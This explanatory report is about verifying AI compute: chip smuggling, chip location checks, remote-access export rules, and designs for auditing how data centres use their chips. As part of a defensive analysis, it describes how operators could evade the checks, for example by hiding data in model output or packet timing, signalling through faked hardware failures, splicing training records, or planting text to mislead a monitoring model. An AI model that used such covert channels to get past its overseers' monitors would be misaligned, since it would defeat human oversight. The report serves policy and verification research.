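Smuggling doesn't change the total number of chips in the world, but it makes the count for each country wrong. If chips are smuggled from Malaysia to China, for example, an observer who subtracts the chips at known sites from Malaysia's legal imports will count the smuggled chips as still in Malaysia.

Public figures for chip smuggling are mostly minimums. In May 2026 the office of US Senator Mike Rounds said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At a rough price of $40,000 for a GPU and its share of a server, that minimum total of $800 million would buy 20,000 GPUs. The true number could be much higher, though the total may also count some chips more than once if several middlemen handled them.

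Prosecutors have described bigger schemes. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An earlier indictment, from November 2025, alleged shipments through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. At the same rough price, a billion dollars would buy 25,000 GPUs, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 46 days. But these charges are allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found.

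Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports his explanation that Nvidia sells to computer makers, which build the machines and sell them to data centres or cloud companies, and that the diversion happened further along, among "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia's sales records would therefore be a poor guide to where the chips are now.

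Senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

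Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (opening statement in Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She cited reports that some had turned up in Shanghai. Even a correct count at a warehouse shows only where the chips were that day.

### Location checks built into chips

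A chip could also report where it is. In the method that *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers most promising, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

If a chip's reply reached a server in Kuala Lumpur after 5 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 750 kilometres. This would rule out Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, but not Singapore. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

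Several servers together can give a more precise location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, which is usually enough to identify the country. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, a figure repeated in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Neither is precise enough to distinguish two data centres on the same industrial estate. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world accurately.

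The calculation depends on identifying the chip correctly. Someone with physical access might extract the chip's secret key, put it in a device near the server in Kuala Lumpur and ship the chip to Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical peculiarities of its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were small.

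In December 2025 Nvidia described its monitoring service as optional software and said its GPUs had no tracking hardware. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the total number of GPUs in use, so we can't tell what share the service covers.

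The Chip Security Act, which was not yet law in early December 2026, would require a check of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. Congress still has to pass this year's defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

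The act would not necessarily put a location check in every chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and counted periodic inspections or inventories as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator could move chips before an inspection it expected. The objection holds if the Commerce Department chooses inspections and announces them in advance, but the text would also allow surprise visits.

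The industry's main objection, that chip tracking may not be feasible, has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's expansion of Fleet Intelligence at the end of November fits his account.

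### How large a hidden data centre could be

Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and that together they could hold a significant amount of computing power. A 100-megawatt site that used about 71 megawatts for its computers could run 49,000 H100s and reach 10^26 operations in about 24 days at full theoretical speed. A site that Epoch AI missed could therefore be large enough to break a rule with that threshold.

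The 100-megawatt figure is not a measured detection limit, though. Epoch AI learns of most sites from announcements, news and other public sources, then looks for them in images. A government hiding a data centre would not announce it, and might put the machines in an old factory that already had a large power supply, or send the waste heat into a river. Epoch AI's success with openly built sites is weak evidence that it would find a hidden one, even one above 100 megawatts.

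Intelligence agencies may do better, though they do not publish how often they succeed. They can take more images, intercept messages and recruit people, and a site of this size needs builders, electricians and suppliers who might talk.

Supply records give a second way to estimate what could be hidden. If a country had acquired a million chips and the observer's count missed 5% of them, 50,000 chips could be in an unknown place, about as many as the 100-megawatt site would hold. A more accurate count would lower the maximum size of a hidden site, even if nobody found the site. The operator could divide the 50,000 chips equally among ten buildings. Each building would then need about 10 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory, though training across them would be slower if the links were poor.

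### When the user is in another country

A customer in Beijing can rent GPUs in Malaysia without moving any of them. Every chip would pass its location check, the import records would be correct and satellite images would show an ordinary data centre. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects to tracking in general on these grounds, noting that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can still help against smuggling, but they cannot identify a tenant.

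Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies. If providers keep a total, they do not publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* contrasts this uncertainty with China's physical supply of chips, which researchers can estimate fairly well. Counting only the chips inside China could therefore seriously underestimate what its companies can train.

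The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

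The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China and certain other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000 whether it does 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers or 2,000 trillion with 8-bit ones. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s in either format, whereas a limit based only on operations would depend on the format.

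This limit is strict compared with 10^26 operations, which would take 750 H100s more than four years. It also covers linked data centres that share work, so a customer cannot avoid it just by splitting a job between two sites. A provider that later starts renting to a restricted company needs permission even for chips it has already installed.

Applying the rule requires knowing who the customer is. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. A tenant who rents through a front company could pass those checks, and one who rents 700 GPUs from each of several unconnected providers might never appear as a large customer at any of them.

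The Vanguard USA reports that the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Officials cannot tell from a chip count whether a customer qualifies, so they would need the provider's records or some way to examine the work the chips are doing.

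## Designs for verifying compute use between parties that do not trust each other

An operator could answer most questions about its racks by handing over every program, model and record of use. No AI company is likely to agree to that, because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model, and the records include customers' private conversations. A government would also have military secrets to protect. But a verifier has no reason to believe the operator's own summary. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a verifier confirm particular facts about a computation without seeing the programs, models or records themselves.

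These designs assume that the operator might cheat, but only if it can still appear honest. This makes verification easier, because the verifier only has to make cheating risky rather than impossible, and it can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme for verifying large training runs, and later designs have built on it. During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights in its memory, and the weights change at every step. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy these weights and compute a hash of the copy. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would store the hash where the operator could not change it. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.

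The operator would also keep a transcript of each run, containing the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector would pick chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the transcript behind each hash. Inventing a different training run that matches the hashes should be extremely hard, so the operator would have to produce the real transcript. The verifier could then check how much computation the run used, what kind of data went in, or anything else the rules covered.

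Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier would repeat only the training between one saved version of the model and the next. It would then compare its result with the later version, allowing for small differences in how chips round numbers. The check would run on secured computers so that the verifier never saw the data directly.

The number of inspections depends on how large a share of the operator's chips the run occupies. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s and has already trained a model up to a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Snapshots from before that point prove nothing, because the operator could have stopped there. Doing as much again over the next year would occupy about 4,030 chips at full speed. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it took at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e^−3, or 95%.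 A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.0403 × 0.95 = 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and 60 inspections spread over the year would find some with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine more than 24,000 of the 100,000 chips a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

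The sample is fair only if the verifier knows about every chip, so the scheme also requires governments to track chips from the factory onwards. It also has a gap for racks with mixed uses, because Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip's software to detect whether the chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone found one, some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots, and the verifier would not know what those chips were doing.

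### Six layers of evidence

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues extended this approach to inference and to non-AI work. The verifier must confirm that declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, and that no undeclared work ran at known or unknown sites. A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could in principle provide all of the verification alone.

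The first layer is built into the chips and relies on attestation. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved low-level software, which could then sign a certificate for every job stating which program and data produced which result. The chip could also count its certificates, so an operator who handed over only 999 of 1,000 would have to explain the missing one. Confidential computing, a related feature, lets two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. However, researchers have repeatedly bypassed security features on leading companies' chips.

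Network taps make up the second layer. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, it can be the same kind of passive splitter that AT&T used to feed room 641A. Taps inside a cluster would capture the results that chips exchange at each training step, but there is far too much of this traffic to store. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single link between servers would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the taps would have to take random samples. Baker and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem to show from the intercepted traffic that the cluster ran only the declared program.

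Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5% of the site's total cost, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the cables that leave the site would cost less than 0.01%, or under $1 million at such a site, because those cables carry much less traffic. Copper cables, which are common within a rack, are much harder to tap because a device has to receive the signal and retransmit it.

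For the third layer, the verifier would attach sensors to measure quantities such as power draw, and use separate, secured computers to check the operator's declarations. The laboratory work on current and energy applies to this layer. Sensors alone cannot show that a declared job took place, so this layer also needs re-execution.

The other three layers depend on people. A whistleblower programme could bring all the relevant staff to an office controlled by the verifier at regular intervals, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. Staff could then compare the operator's statements with what they knew. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would be hard to hide. Secrecy gets easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

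Interviewers would look for inconsistencies between people's accounts, with questions limited to agreed subjects to protect trade secrets. The last layer, intelligence gathering, does not need the operator's consent, but agencies may be unable to show their evidence to other countries.

If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it 1 time in 64. Real failures would overlap, since a small and loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. However, tampering with chips or sensors takes skilled people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could start with little preparation, but that operators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them.

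### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting starts from the fact that a chip working on one job has less time for another. The verifier adds up the hours that all the chips were active and subtracts the hours that the declared work needed:

unexplained chip-hours = active chip-hours − chip-hours needed for declared work

Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work needed 6.9 million, 300,000 remain. At 10^15 operations a second, those hours allow at most 1.08 × 10^24 operations, about 1% of a 10^26 threshold. The verifier could rule out a training run above the threshold that month, but would not know what the chips did in the remaining hours.

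The subtraction is useless if the operator can invent declared work to fill the gap. Re-execution prevents this by showing that a sample of the work gives the recorded results. Re-execution alone would show that the declared jobs were real, but not that no other job ran beside them. Accounting also makes records harder to fake, because faking a convincing record takes computing power and accounting limits how much the operator has to spare.

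The hard part is deciding how many chip-hours a job needed, because a chip may work at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its top speed, depending on the program. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10^24 operations, and the verifier assumes that the chips ran at half their top speed. The verifier would expect the run to have taken about 556,000 chip-hours. If the operator had secretly reached 60%, the run would have needed only 463,000, leaving 93,000 for other work. An honest operator that managed only 40% would have used 694,000 and would have to explain the extra 139,000, even though it spent them all on the declared run.

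Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high efficiency and, if necessary, help honest operators reach it. They also consider ways an operator could inflate its declared work. It could claim the same job several times, which a search for duplicates should reveal, or pad a program with useless instructions that it never ran, which would be harder to catch.

### What 300 random checks can find

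Re-execution is affordable because a small sample can say a lot about a large record. Suppose 1% of the recorded segments are false. The chance that one randomly chosen segment is genuine is 0.99, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

The total number of segments hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well on a record of a billion segments as on one of a hundred thousand.

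| Checks | Chance of finding a 1% share of false segments | Chance of finding a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The larger the cluster, the smaller the share of its work the verifier needs to be able to find. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, 1% of the work equals the output of 2,000 GPUs. At 10^15 operations per second each, those 2,000 GPUs would reach 10^26 operations in about 19 months. With 0.1% of the work, reaching the same total would take nearly 16 years.

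The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that a check always recognises a false segment. If a check recognised only half of them, the chance of detecting at least one with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. The operator must also commit to the record before learning which segments the verifier will choose.

Some kinds of cheating produce very few false segments. An operator could join the records of two real training runs and present them as one. If the combined record had 10,000 segments, only the one at the join would be false, and checking 300 segments would give a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore also want every segment to undergo tests that take little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's parameters.

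An operator could also write a "training" program that reads a finished model hidden in the data and copies it into place. Re-execution would reproduce the result even though no training had happened. To prevent this, the verifier could inspect the program's structure, require the training data to be in random order, or check that the model retains what it has just learned. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of tests would be enough.

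### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) starts from the idea that a secret computation is of little use if nobody can get the result out of the building. It proposes a gateway on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway would hash all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the verifier, and both sides would record when each hash arrived. The operator would keep the original data and might later have to produce any part of it. Because nobody can make up different data to fit an existing hash, the operator could not change the record later.

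The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and a glass splitter on its outgoing fibre gives the operator an identical copy of everything the processor sends. The operator computes the same hashes independently and would notice any extra information, so the two sides do not need to agree on a chip they both trust.

The operator could still hide messages in hashed traffic, either in the arbitrary numbers in each packet's header or in the timing of the packets. The gateway would therefore overwrite those numbers with random ones and release packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two so that neither side could choose the result.

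The largest remaining leak is in the text that an AI model writes. Because of small rounding differences between chips, the verifier cannot predict every word exactly, so the operator has a little freedom to choose words that carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 GPUs, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the arithmetic exactly would close the leak, and the verifier can already do this for inference when the hardware, the software and the number of requests handled together are all the same.

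| Route | What the verifier must trust | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's design, its manufacture and the secrecy of its signing key | That the agreed tests reveal only their result |
| Network taps | That no cable or radio link goes around the taps | That the taps do not pass on what they copy |
| Hashed traffic | Its own processors, the glass splitters, and that the gateway is the only way out | Its own processors and the splitters |

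Nobody has yet built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration. They leave it to others to guard the building, judge whether the declared work is allowed, and look for undeclared sites.

### One request, from the server to the auditor

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines these parts into a complete system. The 2026 working draft, from the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), follows a single request to a chatbot.

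The request and its answer both travel through a tapped cable between the servers and the outside. The tap cannot detect where the request begins or ends, because the cable carries one long stream that also contains file transfers, maintenance commands and other customers' traffic. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier along the split fibre. The operator stores the original data and writes a manifest that matches ranges of hashes to the data they represent, such as the answer to a certain request.

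Weeks later, the verifier picks that range at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a small auditing room inside the operator's data centre. The room holds at least three sets of computers with no other connection to the outside. The operator trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The operator feeds the original data to each set.

Each set of computers first checks that the data match the hashes and the manifest. It then runs the declared model on the same request, with the recorded settings, to see whether the answer is the same. Finally, it checks the request and the answer against the rules, which might cover whether the work was training or inference, whether the model was on an approved list, and whether the answer served a banned purpose. The request stays in the room throughout. The three sets compare their verdicts, and if they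 agree, a very short result leaves the room.

If the operator cannot supply data that match the hashes, it fails the test. If the model gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the settings or a machine may have malfunctioned, so somebody has to investigate. An investigation is also needed if the three sets of computers disagree, and in that case no verdict is released from the room.

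Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the auditing room unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. At present they are slow. On one A100, proving a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. But they are still useful for checking a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day for a cluster of 200,000. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

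### Cloud companies as record keepers

Most of this equipment is meant for use between rival states. A government checking domestic companies could begin with cloud providers, which already know who rents their machines and for how long. Heim and colleagues compare them to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and act against money laundering. A cloud provider could record large customers' use of computing power, check that this use matched what the customers had told the government, and cut off those who broke the rules.

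Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, which weakens this design. A provider in that position would be keeping records on itself or on its most important customer. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, but the government would then need another way to check the records.

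The United States began to implement part of this under Executive Order 14110, which the Trump administration later revoked. Cloud companies were to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access brings back some record-keeping about who the customers are, but not about what they run.

### False alarms, leaks and cost

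Like an alarm from a power detector, a failed check may have an innocent cause, such as a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed for technical reasons, a verifier who checked five million jobs a day would get five false alarms daily. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck an agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheater blame real violations on technical faults.

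Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its normal faults, and agreeing in advance on how an investigation will proceed. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification. If that did not settle the matter, the verifier could ask for a closer inspection, then for the cluster to stop work temporarily. The originals would still be in storage, so inspectors could re-examine them with better software.

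The operator's main worry is that the verifier will use the equipment to spy. The auditing room is the most sensitive place, because a computer that the verifier controls handles models and customers' data there in readable form. Even a deliberate malfunction could leak one bit, since the verifier would see that no verdict had arrived, so the two sides could limit how many faults they tolerate. They could also guard the room very closely, as it might contain only three racks. But every monitored data centre would need such a room, and each would be another place where information could leak.

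Adding equipment to existing data centres is much cheaper than replacing their chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that if the security features of four million H100s proved inadequate, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The estimated cost of taps at the edge of the site is well within that, but it excludes the guards, the auditing room and the shielding against radio signals.

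Even a perfect verification system at every declared site would miss hidden sites. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find chips that tracking misses. Many chips already in use have no such records, so the verifier would have to find out who has them now or accept that some are unaccounted for.

### When permitted and prohibited work share a cluster

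A university might use the same GPUs for weather forecasts in the morning and AI training in the afternoon. If the verifier exempted the forecasts, the operator could label anything a forecast. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move non-AI work to other kinds of chip, or let inspectors see it openly if it is not sensitive. Otherwise the verifier needs a way to check each kind of work. It could rerun a physics simulation from one saved state to the next, much as it would rerun a segment of training.

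Mining is the easiest workload to check because a verifier can confirm with a single calculation that a miner has found a low enough hash, and can estimate the work done from the number of such hashes. A mine that ran on GPUs could therefore account for its chip-hours without showing anyone its software. With Pearl, the verifier would still have to find out which matrices the miner had multiplied.

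### Whether any design would reveal code-breaking or surveillance

Accounting and re-execution can show that an operator departed from its declaration, but they do not specifically detect code-breaking or surveillance. If an operator declared a weather forecast but used the chips to guess passwords, a verifier would expose the lie by repeating a sample of the forecast. If the operator openly declared the password search, the verifier could repeat some of the guesses to confirm the declaration, but this would not show whether the search was legal.

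Small jobs could go undetected. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. In the example with 10,000 chips, the unexplained 300,000 chip-hours equal 417 chips running all month. A police force's face searches, which each take an H200 a few thousandths of a second, would go unnoticed within that margin.

Code-breaking results are also easier to smuggle out because they are short. Cankaya and colleagues point out that an operator could send a message through the gateway by faking hardware failures. If an answer can break off at any of 8,000 points, each fake failure can carry about 13 bits. This is far too slow for smuggling out an AI model, but ten such failures could carry a 128-bit key. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 real failures a day, so ten fake ones might not stand out. To prevent this, the verifier would need to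 monitor the chips' activity as well as the data leaving the building.

The design in Cankaya's system overview comes closest to examining purpose, because the computers in the auditing room can read the requests and answers. They could run an AI model that looks for banned uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, though an operator might hide instructions in the text to mislead that model. Anthropic already has a system, Clio, that analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only general summaries. Clio has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has chosen not to let it trigger penalties automatically.

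Such a model could probably distinguish a tapped telephone call from a television script, but it could not determine whether a court had approved the tap. It could probably also recognise that an approved chatbot was looking for flaws in a cipher, but Anthropic's own research on HAWK would look much the same as an attacker's. Governments would also have to open their intelligence agencies' computers to these checks, and those agencies have the most reason to refuse.

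### When the threshold stops meaning the same thing

A verifier who could count operations perfectly would still have to decide what the count indicated about the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was then the most suitable measure for identifying models that needed oversight, because it rises with a model's abilities and risks. That connection has weakened. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, used 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also improve models by having them practise reasoning or learn from other models' output, and the rules often leave out the compute this takes.

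Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A verifier could have confirmed that each of these models was below the best-known American threshold and still have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

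A fixed threshold can also catch more models than intended. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary developers can cross the threshold, while better algorithms let leading developers stay under it.

Lowering the threshold makes verification harder. With 100,000 H100s, Shavit's scheme needs about 60 inspections a year to catch a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, but 771 to catch one of 9.9 × 10^24. Compute accounting also has to be more accurate. The 300,000 unexplained chip-hours were harmless under a limit of 10^26 operations, but if better algorithms made 10^24 enough for a dangerous model, those chip-hours would cover the whole training run. Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on computing can hold indefinitely,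 and see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build similar models.
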